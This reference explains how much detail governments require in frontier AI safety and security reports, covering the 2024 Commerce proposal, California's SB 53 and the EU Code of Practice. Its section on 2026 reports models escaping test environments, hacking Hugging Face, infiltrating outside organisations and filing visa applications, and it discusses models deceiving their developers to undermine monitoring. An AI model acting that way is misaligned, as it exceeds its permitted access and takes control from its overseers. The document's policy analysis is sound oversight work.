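# How much detail governments can require in reports on frontier AI testing and security

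## What is reported, to whom, and why the level of detail matters

In frontier AI reporting, developers of the most capable AI models tell governments, and sometimes the public, how they test those models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. California and the European Union require some of this reporting. Legislators usually decide who must report by setting a numerical threshold, such as an amount of computing power. Deciding how much detail to require is harder. With enough detail, an official can check a developer's claim instead of taking it on trust, but a more detailed report also does more damage if an attacker or a competitor obtains it.

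### Frontier models, their tests and their weights

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can power many applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models, so the models that qualify change as the field advances. In March 2025 they included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, all of which have since had successors.

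Developers test frontier models mainly for the danger that a model might help someone build a biological weapon, carry out or assist a cyberattack, or act outside its developer's control. Anthropic made these three dangers the only grounds on which the government could block a model in its draft federal bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of what testers look for. In biology, they ask whether a model can tell a user which agents are most hazardous and accessible, or how to acquire or synthesise one. In cybersecurity, they ask whether it can find weaknesses in software and turn them into working attacks, and whether it can copy itself.

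Much of this work is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or do harm. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. A model that fails a task when simply asked to do it may succeed after further training or with the right software tools, so a low score can result from too little elicitation as well as from a weak model.

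Anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers set by training, has the model. A thief can run the copy without the developer's monitoring and retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Safety test results that depend on these safeguards may not hold for the stolen copy, which is a good reason to report on testing and security together. Bommasani and colleagues count the company's own staff as well as outsiders among the possible thieves. In 2025 they could not tell whether leading developers used several known protections, including access controls and insider-threat detection.

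### Who must report and how much they must say

One kind of threshold, the trigger threshold, decides which developers have to report at all. Bommasani and colleagues define it as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value. The quantity is usually the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set it at 10^26. California's law also uses 10^26 and adds heavier duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. Developers can estimate computation before training begins, whereas test results come only after development, but outsiders can hardly verify the figure for computation.

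The other meaning, and the subject of this reference, is the level of detail, or how much information a report gives about one item once the duty applies. Rules can be exact about the trigger and vague about the detail, as Biden's order was. It set the trigger at a precise number of operations but required only "information, reports, or records" on certain activities, and Kolt and colleagues point out that it did not specify what those had to contain.

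Vagueness of this kind can be deliberate. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare specific rules with broad principles for regulating frontier AI. Specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. They recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules over time, with a different balance for different requirements. The paper is about how specifically the state should prescribe conduct, not how much a developer discloses. But a broadly worded reporting duty leaves the level of detail largely to the developer, and a regulator who receives only generalities will find close oversight difficult.

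### Five levels of detail

The scale below was devised for this reference and has no legal standing. It runs from a signed statement with no supporting detail to direct access. The right-hand column shows how a developer might report one invented claim, "the model does not help novices make a pathogen", at each level.

| Level | What the reader gets | The claim at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A signed statement, without the evidence | "I certify that we tested the model and that it does not help novices make a pathogen." |
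| Summary | The main findings and measures in general terms | "In a trial with novices, the model gave no significant help beyond what an internet search offers." |
| Checkable report | Results with enough method, sample size and conditions for an expert to judge the conclusion | "Forty novices used the model with its safeguards off and forty used only internet search; graders who did not know the groups gave their plans 31 and 29 points out of 100 on average, a difference of 2 (95% interval: −5 to 9)." |
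| Raw records | The underlying material, such as transcripts, logs and configurations | "We enclose all eighty participants' session logs, the task sheets, the graders' marks and the model's settings." |
| Direct access | A chance to examine the model, staff, premises or records without taking copies | "Your biologists may question the model and our trial staff on our premises, and may repeat the trial." |

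The interval in the third row is the range of differences that are plausible given the data. It shows an expert that the trial could have missed a gain of up to nine points, and the expert can then ask whether a gain that large would bring a novice closer to a working pathogen. The summary is accurate but omits this. The session logs might also show, for instance, that most participants hardly used the model. With direct access, the regulator can run the test that the developer left out.

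Each item has its own level of detail, so a single document can contain a checkable report on biological tests and only a bare attestation about the encryption of the weights. The risk of a leak does not rise steadily down the table, because raw records leave the agency holding many sensitive files, while direct access need not leave it with any.

### Readers and harms

For Bommasani and colleagues, the two core questions in any disclosure policy are what developers should disclose and to whom. The four most important readers are the regulator that receives the report under the law, other agencies that may know more than the regulator about pathogens or network defence, outside evaluators who test the model or audit the developer, and the public. Bommasani and colleagues often put the public first, because citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice harms before governments do. They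 accept, though, that some information should go only to an agency or a certified auditor.

Kolt and colleagues proposed an early scheme for deciding who should receive which information. Three of the ten writers did the work at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer. Under their proposal, only government receives details of development and deployment, such as a model's architecture, training data and computing resources. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards also goes to independent experts, and to other developers if they contribute their own. An incident report would describe the hazardous use but not how the developer built the model. Developers could also send evidence of dangerous abilities to only some government agencies. A government recipient should be able to keep secrets, understand the information and act on it impartially.

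This sorting protects trade secrets better than it protects defences. In the proposal's worked example for cybersecurity, only government receives the list of known weaknesses in a developer's hardware and software. But competitors and outside experts also receive the results of penetration tests (staged break-ins), complete reports of real breaches and descriptions of access controls, and the material can leak from any of these recipients. Kolt and colleagues concede that their categories overlap and do not draw a precise line between them.

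Disclosure can cause three kinds of harm, and which one is likely depends on who reads the report. An attacker could use a network diagram or an unrepaired weakness to attack the developer. Someone who wants to misuse a model could copy the methods in a transcript where red-teamers got it to give dangerous instructions. A rival could learn how the developer trained its model. Developers also worry about their reputation and about lawsuits. Kolt and colleagues mention that a legal duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously, which should trouble regulators more.

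How far openness and safety conflict is disputed. Bommasani and colleagues think that general information about risks can be public without weakening security, while concrete vulnerabilities should go first to the people who can fix them. Publishing what competitors already know does little or no harm. They argue that companies can also give commercially sensitive material to the government at little risk if the government can keep it safe, though that is a demanding condition. In their view, the industry is still so opaque that it could disclose more without becoming less secure or competitive. The figures they cite make this plausible for public reporting. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores fourteen major developers on what they publish, gave them an average of 47 percent for risks and 31 percent for safeguards. The argument is much weaker for raw records of a company's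 defences, such as network diagrams, because companies withhold these deliberately.

### Trust but verify

California's approach is called "trust but verify", a phrase that Bommasani and colleagues brought into the state's debate. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe it as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, and those who wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. California's law therefore relies on developers, who have much of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. The evidence then informs later policy. Singer and colleagues say that, in putting the law into practice, California still has to decide,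 among other things, how detailed developers' safety frameworks should be.

The level of detail matters because an official who receives only an attestation or a summary can do little except trust it. To verify it, the official needs at least a report that can be checked, or another form of access. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California's SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

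In September 2026 California added two laws on independent auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said that the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", as quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. She has also pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A regulator who relies on an auditor still needs enough detail to judge the audit.

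### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In 2026 developers' own systems reached outside computers during tests. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI admitted that one of its models had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude models had infiltrated three outside organisations. An Anthropic test model also submitted 19 visa applications to the State Department in August and one in May, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. A few months earlier, a developer could have attested in good faith that it tested its models in isolation and been wrong. An expert would have had a chance to notice the error only if the developer had described the test environment. The White House has since told developers that they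 have a duty to report such incidents, but has not said how it will monitor compliance. In November the California governor's advisers went further and recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

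## The 2024 United States proposal and the objections to it

President Biden's 2023 executive order left the Commerce Department to decide what frontier AI developers would have to report. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule, which never took effect. Trade associations thought it would require reports too often and not protect them well enough, while several AI safety organisations wanted the department to ask for more.

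### From a survey to a standing duty

The task went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The Bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. The Act lets the government demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of an industry's capabilities. On 26 January 2024 the Bureau used the Act to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the most powerful models. Judging by later comments from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), the questions touched on benchmark scores, tests for dangerous capabilities, pauses in development and the role of outside evaluators.

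The proposal, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September, would have turned this single survey into an ongoing reporting requirement. Companies that had already answered would have had to report only changes. The requirement would have covered "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent such uses.

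Under the proposal, a company had to notify the Bureau if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. The same requirement applied to acquiring or building a computing cluster, a large group of linked machines, that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had internal connections faster than 300 gigabits a second. A cluster at that limit, running at its full theoretical speed, would reach the training threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, and the Bureau planned a separate survey.

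In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to using computing power as the trigger for reporting, because a model trained with less computing power can be more dangerous than one trained with more. It preferred thresholds based on performance. It also warned that open-source projects often have no clear owner who could answer questions about who possesses the weights.

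The Bureau justified the duty on grounds of national defence. It said it wanted to know which models were reliable and secure enough for military suppliers to build into their products, and whether adversaries might steal a model or use it to develop weapons. Officials could hardly judge this from an attestation or a summary, so for this purpose the Bureau needed, at a minimum, reports it could check.

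### Notices, questions and deadlines

Reporting would have begun with a short notice by email, due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, listing the training runs and clusters the company planned for the following six months. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them all. If the Bureau found the notice or the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit, and another 14 each time the new version still fell short. If the Bureau wanted an answer clarified, the company would have seven days, though it could ask for more time.

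One round each of answers, corrections and clarifications would take up to 51 days, more than half a quarter, not counting the Bureau's reading time. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this by email every quarter for seven quarters in a row.

The substance would have come in the answers to the Bureau's questions, which had to address four topics:

- current and planned training, including the physical and cyber protections that keep sophisticated attackers from interfering with it;
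- who owns and who holds the model weights, and the physical and cyber protections around them;
- the results of red-team tests, with a description of what the company had done to meet its safety objectives;
- other information about safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

### Topics without a level of detail

The Bureau of Industry and Security did not specify how much a company would have to write on any of these topics. It reserved the right to ask about other matters, and it would prescribe the "form and manner" of the answers in instructions that each company would receive after sending its notice. Under the proposed wording, the "results" of a red-team test could have been one sentence, a table of scores with the method behind them, or several thousand transcripts. The Bureau promised "detailed reporting" in its press release, *Commerce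 Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), but the proposed regulation did not define "detailed".

This approach has some merit. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) contrasted the rule with developers' earlier voluntary commitments, under which companies choose what to share and when. Under the rule, the Bureau would have chosen what to collect, and a company that refused could have faced civil and criminal penalties. The Bureau could also have changed its questions as testing methods changed, without amending the regulation. Schuett and colleagues recommend a similar approach, beginning with broad requirements under close oversight.

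The public had to comment on the reporting duty without seeing the questions companies would have to answer, and commenters who otherwise disagreed saw this as a defect. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked the Bureau to draw up a standard questionnaire through an open consultation and to consult again before changing it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that the proposal was not specific enough for companies to put into practice. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the rule, also asked in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) for a clearer description of the required information.

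### Email and storage

The Bureau called the information it would collect "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. It promised to treat all of it as confidential under the Defense Production Act. But it proposed that companies email their quarterly notices and their statements that they had nothing to report. It left the channel for the detailed answers to the later instructions.

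The trade groups objected to somewhat more use of email than the rule proposed. CCIA asked for greater safeguards "beyond email submission as proposed in the rule", apparently assuming that companies would have to email their answers as well as their notices. The Bureau had not proposed that, though it had not ruled it out. Even the notice is worth protecting, since a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would learn from it that a particular company was about to start a very large training run.

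SIIA distrusted email because people often encrypt an attachment and send the password in a separate message, so an intruder who gets into the recipient's inbox has both. The association wanted the Bureau to keep the information in an isolated environment, with careful access controls and limits on copying data out. It pointed to recent breaches of government-held information and suggested, as a possible model, the portal that software makers use to file security attestations with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

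Supporters of the rule also had concerns about how companies would submit their reports. METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, accepted email in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), but wanted it encrypted from end to end. The Bureau would publish an encryption key, and only authorised staff could read what companies sent with it. The Center for AI Policy preferred an encrypted file-sharing platform. Such encryption protects a message in transit but does little once an attacker controls a computer on which an official opens the file. METR therefore also asked for strict access controls, secure hardware and software, and automated defences against phishing. SIIA's isolated storage deals more directly with the danger of a compromised computer, which grows as the Bureau asks for more detail.

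### What industry wanted to cut

CCIA and SIIA both asked for data minimisation, which means collecting no more than the purpose requires. SIIA wanted companies to hand over only records "narrowly tailored" to the national defence concerns that the Bureau had described. It also argued that too much material would make the reports less useful to the Bureau. This is a fair objection to a general demand for raw records, because an agency has to find people who can read them, but a much weaker objection to checkable reports, which are short.

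Besides shorter answers, SIIA asked for room to explain, because a yes-or-no question can mislead. For instance, many safeguards belong to the application built around a model, not to the model. Outside evaluators provide valuable evidence but are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is suitable for release, and SIIA wanted the questions to reflect this.

All three trade groups raised the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request records from a federal agency. CCIA wanted the rule to state that the reports would be exempt, and the Chamber made much the same request. SIIA asked the Bureau to clarify whether it would exempt the reports.

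CCIA and SIIA also wanted fewer reports, proposing one or two a year, and the Chamber proposed one. CCIA asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions. It also wanted a company whose activities had not changed since its first report to be able to say so without reporting everything again. The Bureau had promised a "simple notification" for such cases in its introduction to the rule, but the proposed regulation provided this only for companies with no reportable activity.

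Much of the argument about frequency rested on one estimate. The Bureau expected the rule to cost all respondents together 5,000 hours a year. CCIA and SIIA divided this by the highest number of companies the Bureau expected:

5,000 hours ÷ 15 companies ≈ 333 hours per company per year

That is about 83 hours for each quarterly report, or roughly two months of one person's full-time work a year. CCIA called the figure a vast underestimate. The Chamber, which had surveyed its members, said the work would require the people who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, carry out evaluations and red-teaming, forecast customers' demand for computing, and give legal advice.

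The Chamber also described 333 hours as the maximum that the Bureau expected of each company, but this is an arithmetic error. If the total is fixed at 5,000 hours, the average rises as the number of companies falls. Ten companies would average 500 hours each, and five would average 1,000.

None of the three trade groups offered its own figure. The Center for AI Policy replied that the cost was minimal compared with that of developing large models or running computing clusters. This is surely right for companies able to train at this scale, even if the Bureau's estimate was off by a factor of ten. The estimate's greater weakness is that nobody could check it, because the Bureau had not said whether it wanted summaries of red-team tests or the raw records. A company can write a summary in a few days, but preparing the raw records may require lawyers and security staff to read thousands of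 pages.

### What the safety organisations wanted to add

The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) made the most far-reaching request for detail about tests. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, wanted companies to report all raw data from red-teaming, both the testers' inputs and the model's outputs. It argued that companies usually report averages, which can hide the dangerous cases. It imagined 100 biologists who test a model and find that on average it helps them 10 percent more than other methods in making a biological weapon. Ten of them might have reached 20 percent and ten others nothing at all. When a single attack could be catastrophic, the ten who gained the most matter more than the average.

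This is a good argument for reporting more than an average, but it does not by itself show that raw data is necessary. If a company cannot share the data, the institute suggested reporting the range and distribution of the results instead. That would have revealed the ten successful biologists. An official would need the transcripts to find out what those ten did differently, but the transcripts would also help someone who wanted to repeat what they did.

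Other items on the institute's list carry much less risk. It wanted companies to describe their testing methods and their limits, and to include odd results that testers tend to discard as one-off events. It also wanted an anonymous profile of each evaluator, listing their field, years of experience, type of employer and any conflict of interest. Testers who know little biology may miss a dangerous ability that an expert would have found, and their failure to find it then looks like evidence of safety. A few lines about the testers' backgrounds could show a regulator whether they had the relevant expertise.

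METR focused on which test results the Bureau should ask for. The Bureau's explanation of the rule mentioned tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, finds and exploits software vulnerabilities, influences real or virtual events, or can replicate itself, but the regulation did not. METR wanted the regulation to ask for the results of these tests where a company had conducted them. It also objected to the Bureau's request for information about measures that "improve performance on these red-team tests", because better performance on a test of how well a model assists with biological weapons means a more dangerous model. METR proposed replacing "performance" with "safety".

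METR then suggested specific measures. For biology, these included scores on two sets of test questions and the results of human uplift studies, which compare people who plan a biological weapon with a model's help and people who plan one without it. For cyberattacks, they included Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. A company reporting an uplift study would also describe the kinds of questions used, the participants' time and experience, the software built around the model, and whether the developer had trained the model not to refuse harmful requests. A regulator can therefore ask for a checkable report in a few lines. SIIA warned that benchmarks are imperfect proxies, that developers might game them, and that the field soon replaces them. METR also expected its list to need updating.

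For security, METR proposed a checklist based on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research institute RAND that sorts protective measures into five levels. Companies would mark which measures they had and had not adopted, and describe them. Officials could then compare companies easily, but a thief who obtained the answers could also see which measures each company lacked.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2024), which is concerned with the dangers of AI systems more capable than people, faced this problem directly. It agreed that the information was extremely sensitive but argued that this should not become an excuse for insufficient reporting. Its answer was to sort the information into three tiers:

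| Tier | Information | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Secret advances in algorithms, the location of model weights, details of cybersecurity measures | As few people as possible, with the strongest protection |
| Middle | Results and methods of dangerous-capability tests | Certain agencies and trusted partners |
| Lower | General information | A wider circle, since disclosure would do little harm |

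MIRI was stricter about sharing details of defences than Kolt and colleagues, who would have let competitors and outside experts see descriptions of a developer's access controls. It also asked for far more information than the Bureau had mentioned. Its proposed questions covered the number and types of chips in each cluster, the staff with access to them, how long companies keep activity logs, recent security incidents and near-misses, and employees who had left after handling sensitive information. They also covered who could shut down a cluster and how. On this point, MIRI cited a fire at a French data centre where cutting the electricity took three hours because there was no universal switch. Together, the answers would give an intruder detailed guidance, and MIRI accepted that a leak would be a serious liability. It added that the Bureau would need its own security experts to judge what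 it received.

Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation, proposed that the Bureau interview employees every quarter in addition to collecting written reports. The Bureau would choose the employees itself from a staff list so that it heard from several teams. Employees would also have a protected or anonymous channel to tell the Bureau that their company's reports were inaccurate or misleading. The Future of Life Institute asked for a similar channel, partly because researchers may honestly disagree with their employer's account. Because interviews are a form of direct access, the Bureau would have had only its own notes from the interviews to protect.

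Palisade also asked that companies forecast when they or others would develop models with certain dangerous abilities, so that the government could prepare. It wanted companies to fill in a short form for readers without technical training, in addition to reporting the full results. Such a summary is useful to senior officials as long as specialists have the supporting evidence.

The safety organisations thought that quarterly reports could come too late. The Future of Life Institute wanted companies to report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week of discovering them, and Palisade wanted them to report major improvements with imminent security implications within five days. MIRI suggested about one business week for large training runs that a company had not planned when it last reported. It also warned that fixed reporting dates might tempt companies to start a risky run just after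 a report.

The Future of Life Institute also wanted an outside check on the reports. It proposed a register of large collections of advanced chips, with reports from chip makers and data centres, so that the Bureau could notice if a company trained a large model without reporting it. The register would help enforce the trigger, but it would not show whether the safety tests were any good.

### What became of the rule

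After reading the public comments, LawAI concluded that a court challenge was unlikely and that the reporting duty would last unless the next administration scrapped it. President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order within days (DLA Piper, 2025), as part of his first wave of executive orders (Engadget, *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded*).

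The Bureau had planned to add its reporting duty to the federal regulations as section 702.7 of Title 15. In July 2026, Part 702 still ended at section 702.6, according to eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition of those regulations. The proposal is therefore not in force, though whether the Bureau formally withdrew it is unconfirmed. The regulations still contain the general provisions on industry surveys, including the requirement to comply with the surveys. The Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, which would have given them a legal basis that a new president could not remove by revoking an order.

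## What the laws now in force ask for

Because the Commerce Department's proposal never took effect, the most important binding rules on frontier AI reporting are those of California and the European Union, which require very different levels of detail. California mostly requires summaries, which developers publish on their websites. The EU expects developers to send a regulator a report that an expert can check, with a few raw test records attached. The US federal government has a voluntary agreement with the leading companies and has told them they must report incidents, but no federal statute specifies what a report on a frontier model must contain.

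| Rule | Tests | Security | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments and their results | Summary of how the developer protects unreleased weights | The public; a state office for risks from internal use |
| EU Code of Practice | Checkable report, with at least five raw samples from each relevant evaluation | Description of every protection, with reasons why they suffice (checkable on paper) | The EU's AI Office |
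| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Any documents needed to show compliance; direct access if they fall short | The same | The AI Office |
| White House accord, September 2026 (voluntary) | No report to the government; outside firms audit the company | No separate commitment | The company and its board |
| White House statement, October 2026 | Incidents only, level of detail unstated | Incidents only, level of detail unstated | Federal authorities |

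The level given for each rule is a judgement based on its wording.

### California's summaries

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer has reporting duties as soon as it starts to train a model above the computing threshold. How much it must disclose depends on its revenue. Developers with revenue of $500 million or less do not have to report on tests and need only publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on those uses.

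Developers with higher revenues must also publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

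The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it applies and its use of outside assessors. The developer has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, but can probably do so in general terms, because the law sets no minimum for method or evidence. Only one subject is about theft, and it covers the cybersecurity practices that keep insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights. The law does not mention physical protection, such as guards or locked server rooms.

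When one of these larger developers releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may put this in a system card, the document that many developers already publish with a new model. The law encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice. For a biological test, one sentence saying that the model gave novices no significant help would probably be enough. The developer would not have to say how many novices took part or how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities.

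California legislators had considered requiring more. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces successive versions of the bill, includes a draft that would have made developers publish a protocol describing "in specific detail" how they test for catastrophic risk. The final version requires the framework instead. The draft would have let outsiders judge a developer's methods but not its results, because "in specific detail" applied to testing procedures. Legislators also dropped a requirement for annual audits starting in 2030, though California returned to the subject of audits in its laws of September 2026.

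Developers above the revenue threshold must also send a regular report that goes only to the state. It summarises any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of a model, and it goes to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. Internal use matters because a model can do damage before its release, as happened in 2026. But the duty covers only "any assessment" that the developer has made, so the state learns less from developers that do little assessment.

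The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This gives readers more reason to trust a summary published under this law than a voluntary one. However, the ban on false statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it deters lies better than mistakes. A developer that wrongly but reasonably believed its test environment was sealed would not violate the ban by saying so. The act has no provision for officials to request the test records behind a summary, although a developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years.

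### Short and plain incident reports

SB 53 requires even less detail about incidents. The state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers normally have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

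A short form makes sense for an early warning, because a developer seldom knows the full cause of an incident within days. But under the act, the developer may amend its report when it learns more but does not have to, so officials could close a case without ever receiving an account of the cause. Developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents, although the act's penalties apply only to those above it.

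The definition of a "critical safety incident" excludes much that a regulator might want to know about. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a company's best model, the company would have no incident to report under this law until someone was killed or injured as a result. The act's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, under which property damage from a theft of weights is enough.

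The Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, shows how much reporting duties depend on wording. If nobody was hurt, the intrusion would probably be reportable only under a provision on deception. That provision covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It does not apply in an evaluation the developer designed to elicit such behaviour. Lawyers could disagree about whether the provision covers the intrusion, and the developer makes the first decision about whether to report.

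### The first year of filings

California has not yet published an official account of the filings. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised and combined information about incidents. The public can read the frameworks and transparency reports, but the incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests. The public therefore cannot see how many incidents developers reported in 2026 or how much they wrote about each.

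In November 2026, Singer and colleagues wrote that California still needs, among other things, to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also expected the state to need a stronger system of evaluation. One of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so these concerns may influence how the office applies the law.

SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The review could affect who has to report in future, but it does not cover how much detail their reports must contain. The legislature would have to take up that question separately.

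New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315 respectively, according to Singer and colleagues. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. A developer subject to all three laws has good reason to write one framework and adapt it, so the amount of detail California accepts is likely to affect what the other two states receive.

### The EU's Model Report

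The EU's AI Act puts extra, broadly worded duties on providers of the most capable models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, can use the code to assess compliance.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code, and signing does not prove compliance.

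Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its central document is the Safety and Security Model Report, which the developer writes before putting a model on the market. For tests, the report has to contain all results that are relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, together with:

- how the developer ran and scored the evaluations, and which tasks they involved;
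- how it elicited the model's best performance;
- how the scores compare with those of humans, where applicable, and with those of other versions of the model;
- what access and resources the internal and external evaluators had.

This report is checkable as the five levels define it. An expert who receives it can see whether weak elicitation might explain a low score, which California does not require a summary to reveal.

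The Code also requires the developer to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can ask for more samples afterwards.

Five samples are enough to see what a test looked like but too few to find rare behaviour. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer in one transcript out of ten. The probability that five random samples include at least one such answer is

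1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

or 41 percent. If the dangerous answer occurs in one transcript out of a hundred, the probability falls to about 5 percent, and an official would need some 300 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. The developer's duty to hand over important transcripts partly makes up for this, but it depends on the developer recognising them. The right to request more samples is the better safeguard, provided that someone at the AI Office has time to read them.

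On security, the developer must state its Security Goal, meaning the attackers it intends to withstand, and describe all its protections. It must explain how they meet the goal and how far they follow recognised guidance, such as the RAND report that METR wanted to use in the United States. If it departs from a protection listed in the Code, it must justify the alternative. It also attaches available reports from independent security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. An expert can use this material to judge whether the defences are well designed, but only the reviewers' reports give evidence that they work.

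The developer must also explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margins it has allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions the explanation would no longer hold. The last item is especially useful to a regulator. For example, if a developer argues that a model is safe because it cannot use laboratory software, officials know to ask again when someone connects it to such software. The developer must update the report when one of these conditions occurs and, for its most capable models, must normally update it at least every six months.

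### Timing and proportion

The developer must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model reaches the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. It may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. In that case, the developer must meanwhile provide an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what has changed in the wider risk landscape, but this report need not contain the test results. Customers could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the evidence for its safety.

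Unlike SB 53, the Code states a general principle for how detailed reports should be: "the level of detail in documentation and reporting" should be proportionate to the systemic risk at each stage of a model's life. This is sensible, because a long report on a model with few dangerous abilities wastes the developer's time and the regulator's. But the regulator learns about the risk largely from the report. A developer that underestimates a danger will also tend to write less about it, and the regulator may then think the short report is justified.

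Incident reports have to contain much more detail in the EU than in California. A developer has to give, to the best of its knowledge, the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the developer's response. It also has to provide a root cause analysis covering the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguard that failed. These reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. If a model escaped its sandbox, officials could learn from the analysis which control had failed and ask other developers whether they relied on the same one. California's short and plain statement might show only that a model had escaped.

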